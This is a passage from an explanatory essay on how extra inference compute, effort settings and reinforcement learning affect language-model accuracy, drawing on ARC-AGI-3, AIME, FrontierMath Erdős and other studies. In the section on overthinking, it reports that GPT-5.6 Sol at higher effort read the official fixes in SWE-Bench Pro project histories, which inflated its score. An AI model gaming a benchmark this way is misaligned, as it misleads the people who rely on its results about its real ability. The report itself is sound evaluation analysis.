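| Effort | Standard: score | Standard: cost per game | Provider Adapter: score | Provider Adapter: cost per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $905 | 96.7% | $426 |
| Low | 17.5% | $694 | 98.0% | $387 |
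| Medium | 38.6% | $874 | 98.4% | $351 |
| High | 54.8% | $740 | 99.9% | $342 |
| Xhigh | 59.3% | $678 | 98.4% | $330 |
| Max | 62.7% | $475 | 98.6% | $315 |

With the Standard harness, raising effort from low to max more than tripled the score and cut the cost by almost a third. The model has to reread the state of the game for each move, so thinking longer before each move probably saves money by reducing the number of moves. Total compute then falls as effort rises, and a logarithmic fit of score against cost would show the score falling as cost rises.

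Preserving the reasoning made a much bigger difference than raising the effort. With its reasoning preserved, Astra scored 96.7 percent even when its reasoning effort was set to none. ARC Prize found that the Provider Adapter used 49 percent fewer tokens in total on the games that both harnesses solved. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* reports the same pattern for GPT-5.6 Sol. Retaining its reasoning and condensing long conversations roughly tripled its score while reducing its output tokens.

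These results support the idea that tokens help by storing intermediate results, because the model has to work out again any result that the harness discards. They count against the simpler idea that more tokens mean more accuracy. They may also explain why Astra did better at no effort than at low effort with the Standard harness, which discards hidden reasoning between moves but keeps any reasoning the model writes in its visible notes.

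Comparing effort settings doesn't isolate the effect of token count, because developers train models to respond to the setting, and it may change how a model plans as well as how much it writes. Astra also reportedly loops part of its network. If higher effort meant more loops, the comparison would mix the effect of more depth per token with the effect of longer output. GPT-OSS-20B has no loops, so its results are easier to interpret.

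Differences between models can affect scores far more than effort does. Claude Opus 4.8, an earlier Anthropic model, scored 1.5 percent on ARC-AGI-3 in a run that cost over $10,000, or about $180 per game. Spending more would have done little to close the gap to Astra.

Newer scores on this benchmark are so close to 100 percent that extra effort can't add much to them, which makes its effect hard to measure. In November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 100 percent, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09 and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72. Extra effort can still lower the cost, as it did for Astra.

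### Nineteen open models

Prucs and colleagues estimated how many operations 19 open models used per question on five benchmarks, and plotted accuracy against that number. The best models form a frontier. A model is on it if no other model is more accurate with fewer operations. On each benchmark, the frontier rises steeply at first and then levels off, much earlier for GSM8K and MATH-500 than for AIME 2025 and GPQA.

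They estimate that accuracy on the two easier benchmarks levels off below 10^16 operations per question. This is a loose bound, since by their formula a model with 8 billion parameters would have to write about 160,000 tokens to reach it. The difference between easier and harder benchmarks is clearer in the scores. Gemma 3 12B, which is not a reasoning model, already solves 89.4 percent of GSM8K, and the best model solves 95.3 percent, which leaves about 6 points for long reasoning to add. On AIME 2025, Gemma solves 20.0 percent and the best model solves 83.3 percent, which leaves more than 60.

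Small models that reason at length can outperform much larger ones that don't. Qwen3-4B-Thinking scores 76.7 percent on AIME 2025, almost three times the score of Gemma 3 27B. Prucs and colleagues conclude that thinking can make up for a lack of parameters. As with any comparison between models, though, part of the difference is due to training.

There are limits to this substitution even when the models share a recipe. Laber, Shafi and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, tested five models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, all of which DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1. One task was to add up n numbers between 0 and 100. The chance of a correct total fell roughly exponentially with n:

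chance of success ≈ e^(−n/ν)

This formula leaves out a constant for the success rate on very long sums. The fitted ν was about 26 for the smallest model and 364 for the largest. If the formula describes a fixed risk of error for each number added, that risk is 3.7 percent in the smallest model and 0.3 percent in the largest. All five models wrote out their reasoning, and token use on correct answers did not change systematically with size. The larger models did better because their steps were more reliable, and the smaller ones did not make up the difference by writing more.

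Compute also grows faster than the number of tokens, because attention processes more text at each step. In the three models that Prucs and colleagues examined for this, attention took about 12 percent of the operations at 4,000 tokens and over half at 32,000. Doubling the length of a long answer therefore more than doubles the compute it requires.

### Whether reinforcement learning adds ability

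Training on checkable answers can only reinforce what the model already sometimes produces, which raises the question of whether it teaches anything new. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* using pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts.

They found that models trained with reinforcement learning did better with one attempt, but that the base models caught up and often overtook them as k grew into the hundreds. An invented example with two problems shows how this can happen:

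| | Problem A, one attempt | Problem B, one attempt | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10% | 1% | 5.5% | 96% |
| After reinforcement learning | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

After training, the model was much more likely to find the solution to A but no longer found the solution to B. Yue and colleagues conclude that current methods mostly make the model favour solutions the base model could already find, and narrow the range of problems the trained model can solve. They saw the same pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images. By contrast, fine-tuning on a stronger model's chains of thought added solutions that the base model lacked.

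One objection is that guessing can succeed when k is large. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses have a 64 percent chance of including the right one. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) therefore counted an attempt only if its reasoning was also correct, as judged by another model. By this measure, DAPO-Qwen-32B, a published model that another team had trained with reinforcement learning, stayed ahead of its base model on AIME at every k. Guessing can't explain everything, however. Yue and colleagues checked some of the base models' reasoning by hand and found valid solutions. Also, a random guess almost never produces a working program.

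Another reply is that the training runs were too short. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues at Nvidia trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on a wide range of tasks. On some of these tasks, it succeeded where the starting model had failed every attempt. The starting model had already learned from R1's chains of thought, so the result shows that long training can add abilities to a reasoning model, but it is weaker evidence about a raw base model.

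On long problems, it is hard to distinguish making a solution more likely from adding an ability. If a solution has 200 steps and the base model gets each right with probability 0.9, it will complete all of them about once in 1.4 billion attempts. Raising the probability for each step to 0.999 gives a success rate of 82 percent. The base model could in principle already produce the solution, but nobody could have found it by sampling. Epoch AI argues that reinforcement learning does let models complete tasks that no amount of test-time compute would have solved before. In September 2026, Laber and colleagues still described the extent of reinforcement learning's contribution as debated.

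The view that tokens produce the accuracy can hold whether or not training only makes good chains of thought more frequent. The base models in Yue and colleagues' tests also wrote out their reasoning, so even if that is all training does, the accuracy still comes from the chains.

### Whether the gains stay expensive

Ord argues that progress through reasoning brings a lasting cost, because reinforcement learning helps mainly by enabling models to make use of longer answers, which make every query more expensive. A training run that costs $100 million adds one cent to the cost of each of 10 billion queries, and less if there are more of them. The added cost per query of using ten times as many tokens doesn't fall as the number of queries grows.

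He also thinks that reinforcement learning itself gives poor returns. On OpenAI's chart for o1, 100 times more training compute raised accuracy from about 33 to 66 percent, roughly half the gain from 100 times more inference. At half the slope, matching the rise from 20 to 80 percent takes 100 × 100 = 10,000 times more training compute. (With 33 points instead of exactly half of 60, the answer is about 4,300, so the estimate is sensitive to small errors in reading the chart.)

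Epoch AI agrees that the gains from reinforcement learning come largely through longer outputs, but disputes that these outputs stay expensive. Reaching about 27 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, took 43 million output tokens with o4-mini in April 2025 and 5 million with GPT-5.2 in December. Because each token had become more expensive, the cost fell only about threefold, a rate of about fivefold per year. Across tasks, Epoch AI estimates very roughly a five- to tenfold fall per year. It also considers the evidence on reinforcement learning too thin to support the 10,000-fold figure, and cites a smaller-scale study in which a better algorithm more than doubled the slope.

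*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) also finds that the price of a given benchmark score has fallen remarkably fast, but that much of the progress on advanced benchmarks has required more expensive models. Ord is right about the newest abilities and Epoch AI about older ones, so the higher costs fall mainly on people who always need the best model. GPT-6 Astra, for example, costs about 60 percent more per task at max effort than GPT-5.6 Sol. Epoch AI also acknowledges that small models trained to imitate large ones tend to look better on benchmarks than they are, which would make the fall in cost seem faster than it is.

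Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* adds that compute per task can rise because models use more compute on the same task or because they complete larger tasks, which take more work. If a model once fixed a bug for $1 and now writes a whole program for $50, the cost per task has risen fiftyfold, but a programmer would also have charged more for the program. Redwood Research thinks most recent progress probably doesn't come from an unsustainable increase in spending on the same tasks.

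Human cost is therefore a useful comparison, and people are still far cheaper on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize paid its participants about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses, compared with $315 for Astra at its cheapest. If the cost of achieving Astra's performance fell fivefold each year, it would fall to $13 in about two years, or in about 17 months if it fell tenfold each year.

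## Whether extra compute helps most on the hardest problems

The simplest use of extra compute is to try a problem again. With a success rate of q per attempt and a perfect checker to pick out any correct answer, the chance of solving it within K independent attempts is, as explained earlier,

1 − (1 − q)^K

With 20 attempts, this gives:

| Success rate per attempt | After 20 attempts | Gain in points | Share of failures removed |
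|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100% | 10 | 100% |
| 50% | 100% | 50 | 100% |
| 15% | 96% | 81 | 95% |
| 5% | 64% | 59 | 62% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 2 | 2% |

Extra attempts add the most percentage points on problems of middling difficulty. Easy problems leave little to gain, and 20 attempts are far too few for very hard ones. As the number of attempts grows, the largest gain shifts to harder problems. It occurs at a single-attempt success rate of 50 percent with two attempts, about 15 percent with 20, and about 0.7 percent with 1,000. A problem with a success rate of 0.1 percent gains almost nothing from 20 attempts, but 1,000 attempts raise its chance of being solved to 63 percent.

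The share of failures removed is 1 − (1 − q)^(K − 1), which is always higher for easier problems. So even in this idealised case, whether hard problems benefit most depends on how many attempts we can run and on whether we measure points gained or the share of failures removed.

### When a long attempt builds on itself

The formula assumes that every attempt starts from scratch. This assumption can be badly wrong for a single long attempt, because a model may find a promising idea early and need the rest of its tokens to develop it.

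Take an invented model that writes proofs in blocks of equal length. In each block it has a 10 percent chance of finding a workable strategy, and it then needs two more blocks to complete the proof. A one-block attempt always fails, so q is zero and the formula predicts that more compute will never help. With eight blocks to spend, the actual chances are:

| How the model spends eight blocks | Chance of a proof |
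|---|---|
| Eight attempts of one block | 0% |
| Two attempts of four blocks | 34% |
| One attempt of eight blocks | 47% |

Hasan, Jain and Samin (2026), in *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?*, therefore split success into discovery and execution:

chance of success within K blocks = Σ p(k) × ε(K − k + 1)

The sum runs over k from 1 to K. p(k) is the chance that the model first finds a viable strategy in block k, and ε(j) is the chance that it completes the proof within j blocks, counting the one in which it found the strategy. If the model always completes the proof in the block where it finds the strategy, this reduces to the repeated-attempt formula.

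They tested four models on 57 olympiad problems, with blocks of 200,000 output tokens. To measure execution separately, they gave the models a correct strategy in at most 25 words. GPT-5.5 then completed 162 of 171 proofs in the first block, so it had little to gain from continuing. The simple formula predicted its unaided results well. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 113 proofs in the first block and 153 by the eighth. For Opus, the simple formula was typically off by about 7 solved trials out of 171, and the best version of the two-part formula by about 3.

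Hasan and colleagues also prove that if strategies are rare enough and execution benefits from more blocks, one long attempt beats any way of splitting the budget. Strategies are rare on hard problems, so a long attempt may be the best use of compute on them, provided the model keeps making progress. Not every model did. At each checkpoint, the researchers compared continuing an attempt with starting again. Always restarting was much better for Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, while always continuing was somewhat better for Opus 4.8.

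The sketches came from reference solutions, so they may be easier or harder for a model to carry out than its own strategies. Hasan and colleagues also counted a problem as solved if the proof passed at any checkpoint, so their curves cannot fall even if a model later replaced a correct proof with a wrong one.

### Without a reliable checker

Few problems come with a perfect checker. If a system takes a majority vote instead, extra attempts make the model's most common answer more likely to win, whether or not it is right. On a question with two possible answers, voting over 21 attempts raises accuracy to 83 percent if the model is right 60 percent of the time, but lowers it to 3 percent if the model is right 30 percent of the time. With more than two possible answers, a correct answer can win with a minority of the votes, but only if the wrong votes are spread across several answers.

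A fallible checker also works worst on hard problems. Suppose it accepts every correct answer and 5 percent of the wrong ones, and the system returns the first answer it accepts. By the formula given earlier for a model that checks its own results, final accuracy is 95 percent when q is 0.5, but only 17 percent when q is 0.01, because most of the answers that pass are then wrong. More attempts can't raise either figure.

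Park, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Funnel of Thoughts*, measured the gap between voting and perfect checking. They ran six open reasoning models 32 times on each problem from four collections of competition mathematics:

| Problems | One attempt | Majority vote | Perfect checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder (AIME 2024 and 2025) | 60.7% | 75.0% | 83.1% |
| Easier (AMC 2023 and MATH-500) | 93.8% | 96.5% | 99.1% |

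Voting raised accuracy by 14.3 points on the harder problems and 2.7 points on the easier ones, but it removed a smaller share of the errors on the harder problems (36 percent, compared with 44 percent on the easier ones). With a perfect checker, the shares were 57 percent on the harder problems and 85 percent on the easier ones. The formula shows the same contrast between absolute gains and shares of errors removed.

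### Results by difficulty

In the 2024 study described earlier, Snell and colleagues sorted MATH problems into five bins by how often PaLM 2 solved them. Extra compute helped on easy and medium problems, but no method made much progress in the hardest bin, where putting the compute into a larger model worked better. On the easiest problems, searching hard for solutions that a learned checker rated highly could lower accuracy, because the search turned up wrong solutions that the checker mistakenly rated highly. PaLM 2 predates training for long reasoning, so which problems count as hard has since changed a lot.

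*CoT2-Meta* (2026), a method for steering a search among partial solutions, showed a similar pattern. It had its largest absolute advantage on the middle levels of MATH, where it scored 79.5 percent with a budget of 16, compared with 42.5 percent for a single attempt. It still helped on the hardest level, but by less.

*Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues, 2026) reports a different result. The researchers tested four ways of spending more compute with Llama 3.1 70B on 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The model voted over several attempts, revised its own answer, debated with copies of itself, or merged answers that several copies had proposed. The researchers called a question easy if the model solved it in more than 75 percent of 20 ordinary attempts, and hard if it did so in fewer than 25 percent. The table compares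 ordinary chain of thought with the average result at 15 to 20 times the compute. The last two columns are calculated from the accuracies.

| Difficulty | Chain of thought | 15–20 times the compute | Gain in points | Share of errors removed | Odds of a correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 94.4% | 96.6% | 2.2 | 39% | × 1.7 |
| Medium | 53.0% | 61.5% | 8.5 | 18% | × 1.4 |
| Hard | 8.4% | 17.4% | 9.0 | 10% | × 2.3 |

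Extra compute raised accuracy by the most percentage points on hard questions, but it eliminated the largest share of errors on easy ones. Per 1,000 easy questions, wrong answers fell from 56 to 34. Per 1,000 hard questions, correct answers rose from 84 to 174, leaving 826 wrong.

Hard questions gained only half a point more than medium ones. That difference is too small to mean much, because accuracy on hard questions rose by 3.2 points between the last two budget levels after falling by 0.5 before that. Sorting questions by past success also favours the hard group. A question that the model normally solves 30 percent of the time may land in that group after an unlucky set of attempts, and its score will tend to rise on any new run, even without more compute. If the baseline comes from the same 20 attempts, this makes the gain on hard questions look larger and the gain on easy ones look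 smaller.

MMLU-Pro questions also have up to ten options, so the model's 8.4 percent on hard questions is about the guessing rate. It must have kept choosing the same wrong option on many of them. Wunderlich and colleagues still raised accuracy well above the guessing rate with more compute, so better guessing can explain only a small part of the gain.

### When a problem gets longer

With problems of adjustable length, researchers can see how quickly difficulty outruns extra attempts. Laber and colleagues, whose results on adding long lists of numbers appear above, found a roughly exponential decline in success on other tasks too, such as checking whether brackets match and whether a string contains an even number of ones. The scale of that decline, ν, grows more slowly than the number of parameters, N. For addition,

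ν ∝ N^0.69

with a 95 percent interval for the exponent from 0.53 to 0.85. Doubling the parameters therefore multiplies ν by about 1.6, and doubling the length that a model can handle takes about 2.7 times as many parameters.

Retrying is a much less effective way to solve longer problems. For the smallest model, with ν at about 26, the simple exponential gives a 2 percent chance of adding 100 numbers correctly and a 0.05 percent chance of adding 200. The number of attempts needed for an even chance rises from 33 to about 1,500. Going from 200 to 400 numbers would multiply the attempts needed by more than 2,000. All five models came from DeepSeek's imitation training, on base models from two families, so the exponent may not hold elsewhere. But as long as success falls exponentially with length, the number of attempts needed grows exponentially.

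The same arithmetic is relevant to a well-known dispute. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple gave reasoning models puzzles of increasing size, including the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time. Ordinary models did as well as or better than reasoning models on small puzzles. Reasoning models did better on medium-sized ones, and both kinds failed completely on large ones. As the puzzles neared the size at which reasoning models failed, those models began to write less, although they had tokens left.

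A model's accuracy can collapse suddenly as puzzles get harder, even if the way it works doesn't suddenly change. A Tower of Hanoi puzzle with n disks takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, so each added disk roughly doubles the length of the solution. If a model gets each move right with probability 0.99, it solves 28 percent of puzzles with 7 disks, 8 percent with 8 disks and 0.003 percent with 10. It would need about 20,000 attempts for an even chance of solving a 10-disk puzzle. If it instead checked every move and corrected nine out of ten mistakes, it would solve the 10-disk puzzle in a single attempt 36 percent of the time. Extra compute can therefore help a great deal on long problems if it is used to make each step more reliable.

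Alex Lawsen's rebuttal, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), pointed out that some of the puzzles had no solution. In one, six or more pairs of people have to cross a river in a boat that holds three, which the puzzle's rules make impossible. He also argued that the longest Tower of Hanoi solutions exceeded the models' output limits, and reported that models succeeded on 15 disks when they could write a program that prints the moves. However, such a program takes only a few lines, and writing it shows that a model knows the method, but not that it can carry out 32,767 moves without a mistake. Output limits also don't explain failures at 10 disks, because the 1,023 moves required fit easily.

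*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) repeated both tests. The models solved river crossings with more than 100 pairs when a solution existed, so the earlier collapse on that puzzle came from including versions that can't be solved. In the Tower of Hanoi, they still had trouble at around 8 disks, even when they could work through it a few moves at a time. Accumulating errors can explain this, but not why the models wrote less as the puzzles became harder.

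### Open problems in mathematics

*FrontierMath Erdős* is a benchmark of 68 problems posed or popularised by the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved as of August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language for proofs that a computer can check. Lean is very close to a perfect checker, but proofs can be much longer in it. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the example of an AI proof that took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical prose and 1.2 million lines in Lean, mostly because it relied on a result that nobody had yet formalised.

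Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, gave five models one attempt per problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68, and GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5 and two versions of Claude Fable solved none. They then made further attempts with Astra, often with larger budgets. Across all attempts Astra solved 5 problems:

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
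|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 others | 0 of 172 | |

Adamczewski and Bloom spent over $220,000 in total, about 11 times the cost of the benchmark run with Astra, and the number of solved problems rose from 2 to 5. The three additional problems lie between those Astra solved every time and those it never solved. The repeated-attempt formula predicts the largest gains in this range.

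Besides more attempts, larger budgets per attempt probably mattered, since every solution to those three problems cost more than $300. Astra also solved problem 1 in the benchmark run. Its prices weren't yet public, so the software metered its spending at GPT-5.6 Sol's lower prices and let attempts cost as much as $572. After recalculating the costs, Adamczewski and Bloom didn't count that solution towards the score. They describe the additional attempts as unsystematic because the budgets and the agent's setup varied.

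More attempts might still help, despite the 172 failures. If Astra's success rate on each of these problems were 1 percent, there would be an 18 percent chance of seeing no successes. An even chance of solving a given problem would then take 69 attempts, or about $21,000 at $300 each. If the rate were 0.01 percent, an even chance would cost about $2 million.

Problems that one system fails to solve may also be solvable by another. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a results page last updated on 29 October, reports that people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, many of them in a release of proofs by OpenAI. At least five of those 17 must be among the 56 that Astra failed every time.

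### When longer thinking lowers accuracy

In the results above, extra compute was at worst wasted, but it can also do harm. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), Gema, Hägele and colleagues built tasks on which longer reasoning made models less accurate. In one kind of task, the model must count the fruits of someone who has an apple and an orange, and the question includes an irrelevant probability about the type of apple. The answer is two, but Claude models became more likely to use the irrelevant number as they reasoned for longer. OpenAI's o-series models resisted such distractions better, but when a question only resembled a familiar problem, they tended to apply that problem's solution anyway. When models had to predict students' grades, longer reasoning led some of them to rely less on the most useful information. Giving them a few worked examples largely corrected this.

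Most of these questions need very few steps, so they are mainly evidence of harm on easy problems that contain a trap. The researchers also found declines on logic puzzles with many constraints, which are hard. But they chose the tasks to bring out such failures, so we can't infer from their results how often longer thinking does harm in ordinary use.

In *When More Thinking Hurts*, Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) report a decline on ordinary competition problems. They tested s1 and a version of DeepSeek-R1, both open models with 32 billion parameters, on the 60 problems of AIME 2024 and 2025. They controlled the length of the reasoning by extending it with the "Wait" method described earlier and cutting a model off when it reached the limit.

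| Thinking tokens | R1-32B | s1-32B |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 37.8% | 33.2% |
| 4,000 | 46.5% | 41.8% |
| 8,000 | 53.8% | 47.1% |
| 12,000 | 55.8% | 47.6% |
| 16,000 | 54.9% | 45.8% |

Accuracy peaked near 12,000 tokens in both models. On MATH-500, the best budget for R1-32B rose from about 1,000 tokens at the easiest level to 7,500 at the hardest. If this is right, extra thinking starts to reduce accuracy later on harder problems than on easy ones.

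The decline after 12,000 tokens is very weak evidence, however. For R1-32B it is 0.9 points, or about half a problem out of 60. The researchers describe their outputs as deterministic, so every score should correspond to a whole number of problems, but 55.8 percent of 60 is about 33.5. They also count, for each budget, the correct answers that turned wrong between that point and 16,000 tokens. This count should never rise as the starting budget increases, but the published figures rise from 31 to 83. The gains at low budgets are large enough that some errors of this kind would not erase them, but the decline at the end may not be.

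Adding "Wait" forces a model to continue after it has finished, which may also act as a hint that its answer is wrong. In one of Zhou and colleagues' examples, R1-32B reached the correct answer of 220 by 4,000 tokens, then changed it to 198 on the grounds that it had overcounted. A model that reasoned for 8,000 tokens without being forced to continue might have used them differently.

### Long answers and imposed budgets

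Wrong answers tend to be longer than correct ones, partly because hard problems lead to both long answers and mistakes. In the 115,200 attempts that Park and colleagues collected, correct ones averaged 5,575 tokens and wrong ones 16,128. Attempts that never reached an answer averaged 31,319.

Such a gap can arise even if extra thinking always helps, as in this invented example, in which each of the four cases is equally common:

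| Problem | Length of answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 4,000 tokens | 90% |
| Easy | 6,000 tokens | 95% |
| Hard | 14,000 tokens | 30% |
| Hard | 18,000 tokens | 40% |

Longer answers are more accurate on both problems. Yet correct answers average about 8,100 tokens and wrong ones about 14,700.

Comparing attempts at a single problem controls for differences between problems, but the attempts can still differ in ways other than length. One attempt may be long because the model started with a bad approach and generated thousands of tokens to fix it, in which case the mistake caused the length. To find out whether length itself causes errors, researchers have to vary the token budget on the same problems and keep everything else the same.

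Zhou and colleagues tried to rule out an effect of the added "Wait" by looking at 312 answers that R1-32B had extended beyond 8,000 tokens by itself. Accuracy was 52 percent for answers of 8,000 to 10,000 tokens and 47 percent for those of 12,000 to 16,000, a decline similar to that of the forced answers. But the longest of the 312 answers probably came from the hardest problems, so the two declines may have different causes.

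Park and colleagues came closer to testing this. They ran 32 attempts at a problem in parallel and stopped those that used words such as "Wait" and "perhaps" the most. Attempts that already had an answer kept their votes. Stopping the others changed whether the final vote was correct in only 20 of 3,600 cases, with 12 becoming correct and 8 becoming incorrect. Continuing those attempts would therefore have been mostly a waste of compute, at least when 31 others were available. It would rarely have done harm either, because otherwise stopping them should have noticeably improved accuracy.

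### Whether newer models overthink

Effort settings change a model's budget on the same problems without forcing it to continue, and in 2026 raising them has sometimes lowered accuracy slightly. *Can LLMs in Draft-Verify-Revise Pipelines Resolve Deictic Ambiguity?* (2026), which tested whether models can work out what words such as "this" refer to, found that accuracy dipped in three cases when effort was raised by a step. One was from high to max in Claude Opus 4.6, and the others were in two Gemini 3 models. In *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026), where models choose the meaning of a word in context, higher effort lowered Grok 4.3's accuracy from 93.1 to 92.9 percent. GPT-5.5 rose only from 95.0 to 95.6, while the much weaker GPT-5 Nano rose from 77.0 to 84.3. The same questions were harder for Nano, so it had more room to improve.

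An agent can also fail at higher effort on a task it solved at a lower setting. In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on mathematics, science and longer computer tasks. When they raised GPT-5.6 Sol from high to xhigh effort on Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 command-line tasks, it solved 5 new tasks and failed 8 it had solved before. Those failures could easily be due to chance, although they look like overthinking. A model with a 50 percent chance of solving a task will succeed in one run and fail in the next a quarter of the time, even at the same setting. When the researchers repeated a similar test four times, such reversals occurred about as often as chance would predict.

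They also tried a simple rule that starts at the lowest effort and moves up only after an answer fails a check. For every model and benchmark, it solved at least as many tasks as always using the top setting. But the rule gives a model several attempts and a reliable checker, while the top setting gives it only one attempt, so this result doesn't mean that less thinking is better.

More effort can raise scores without better problem-solving. On SWE-Bench Pro, where models fix software, GPT-5.6 Sol read the official fix in the project's history on 15.9 percent of tasks at low effort and 75.0 percent at xhigh. When the researchers removed the history and restricted internet access, its success rate at xhigh fell from 77.3 to 59.1 percent. A large gain on hard tasks may therefore come from finding existing answers more often.

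On some hard problems, frontier models gain little from more thinking because it can't supply what they lack. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) tests models on counting objects and tracing paths in images, which people do far better. Going from no reasoning to xhigh effort made GPT-5.5 almost 100 times as expensive per question and raised its accuracy from 2.4 to 10.6 percent. Claude Fable 5 didn't improve at all, even at 31 times the cost. The study attributes the failures to models not getting the right information out of the image. In *From Pixels to BFS* (2026), GPT-5.4 solved 13 of 16 hard mazes at both low and medium effort, but this limit was specific to the model, since GPT-5.5 solved all 16 at medium.

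*SciResearch-Eval* (Weston, Torres Contreras and Gongora, 2026) reports the largest gain on tasks that a model normally fails. A model has to measure the thermal properties of a material by designing heating experiments and fitting a simulator to the results. In 38 of the tasks, the simulator leaves out some real physics, such as a glued joint inside the sample, so a fit can look good and still give wrong values. For each property, the model reports a range that it is 95 percent sure contains the true value. Its score is the width of the range, on a logarithmic scale, plus 40 times the distance by which the range misses the true value. Lower scores are better, and a score above 1 means the model was confidently wrong.

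| Model | Score at default effort | Best score at any tested setting | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.77 | 0.028 | 28-fold |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.35 | 0.12 | 11-fold |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.75 | 0.097 | 8-fold |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.037 | 0.018 | 2-fold |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.39 | 1.33 | none to speak of |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 1.76 | 1.73 | none to speak of |

On tasks where the simulator had no flaws, every model already had a median score of 0.010 or better at default effort, which left almost no room for improvement. The gains on the flawed simulators required much more reasoning, 13 to 31 times as much for the Claude 5.5 models at maximum effort. Choosing the best setting after seeing the results makes the gains look slightly larger, but not by enough to explain an 11-fold improvement.

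Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 4.5 did about equally badly at default effort, so by that measure the tasks were equally hard for both, but more reasoning helped one a great deal and the other hardly at all. As with Opus 4.8 on the olympiad proofs, a low success rate on short attempts isn't enough to determine whether a model needs a few thousand more tokens or can't solve the problem at all.

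## Whether reasoning models compute more per token or only for longer

A reasoning model runs its layers more times per answer than an ordinary model, but its training might also change what the layers do each time. Hu and colleagues looked for such a change by comparing Qwen2.5 base models of four sizes with versions that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on chains of thought generated by R1. The fine-tuning did not change the number of layers.

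They found no significant difference in effective depth. In the 14B model on GSM8K, refinement starts at layer 31 of 48 in both versions, according to the cosine measure. They conclude that reasoning models probably do better because they can reason over longer texts, not because they compute more deeply for each token.

On the AIME24 problems, the layer at which refinement takes over changed as follows, from the base model to the fine-tuned one:

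| Model | Cosine | Divergence | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B (28 layers) | 17 → 18 | 24 → 25 | 24 → 25 |
| 7B (28 layers) | 17 → 17 | 24 → 25 | 25 → 25 |
| 14B (48 layers) | 31 → 31 | 43 → 42 | 46 → 45 |
| 32B (64 layers) | 47 → 47 | 60 → 58 | 61 → 59 |

Across all three datasets, refinement in the two larger models started earlier after fine-tuning in 13 of 18 comparisons and never started later. In the two smaller models, it started later in 10 of 18. Most of these shifts are only one or two layers, and the measures are too unstable to detect changes that small. The implausible reading mentioned earlier, near the bottom of the stack, came from one of the R1-trained models. Ordinary instruction tuning also moved the 14B model's cosine reading on GSM8K by two layers, more than training on R1's chains did. A large increase in the depth used therefore looks unlikely in the larger models,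 but a small one could have gone unnoticed.

The fine-tuned models learned by imitating R1's text, without large-scale reinforcement learning of their own. Reinforcement learning rewards anything that leads to a correct answer, so it could in principle change the layers in ways that imitation doesn't. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives some reason to doubt this. It finds that reinforcement learning helps mainly by changing which token the model chooses at the few positions where it is uncertain, and that the new choices are tokens the base model already considered likely. If so, the layers would process most tokens much as before. The few tokens that changed might still need more layers, but they would barely affect an average over a whole answer.

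### A later drop in uncertainty

Meng, Xie and Chen (2026), in *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning*, report that reinforcement learning changes how predictions develop across the layers. They used the logit lens to read predictions at several depths and measured the entropy of each, which is how widely it spreads probability across tokens. An entropy of 2.5 nats is equivalent to an even choice among about 12 tokens, and 5 nats to an even choice among about 148. In the base version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, entropy fell below 2.5 nats by layer 10 of 28. In a version trained with reinforcement learning, it stayed above 5 nats until between layers 15 and 20. DeepSeek-Math-7B showed the same pattern, with a smaller gap between the two versions.

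The lens can show near-certainty about a token that later layers replace, so low entropy doesn't mean that a layer has found the final prediction. Training may also have changed how well the output step decodes the middle layers. The full set of curves covers only problems that the trained model solved and the base model got wrong, so it mixes the difference between the models with the difference between right and wrong answers. Meng and colleagues found that entropy tends to drop later for right answers even within a single base model, but that effect is small, so it probably doesn't account for the whole gap.

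Late layers also appear to be more active when a model writes out its reasoning. In *The Tell-Tale Norm*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) found that the running vector in Qwen3 models was longer when the models reasoned before answering than when they answered directly, with the widest gap in the late layers. Suppressing the tokens with the longest vectors in those layers hurt performance more than suppressing random tokens.

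But the two ways of answering also produce different text. Zhang and colleagues found that words such as "if" and "but" stand out in late layers, and that vector length rises with the uncertainty of the final prediction. A chain of thought probably contains more such words than a direct answer, so the average vector could get longer even if the model processed each word as before. The same problem affects any average over the tokens of an answer, including the best-known measure.

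### The deep-thinking ratio

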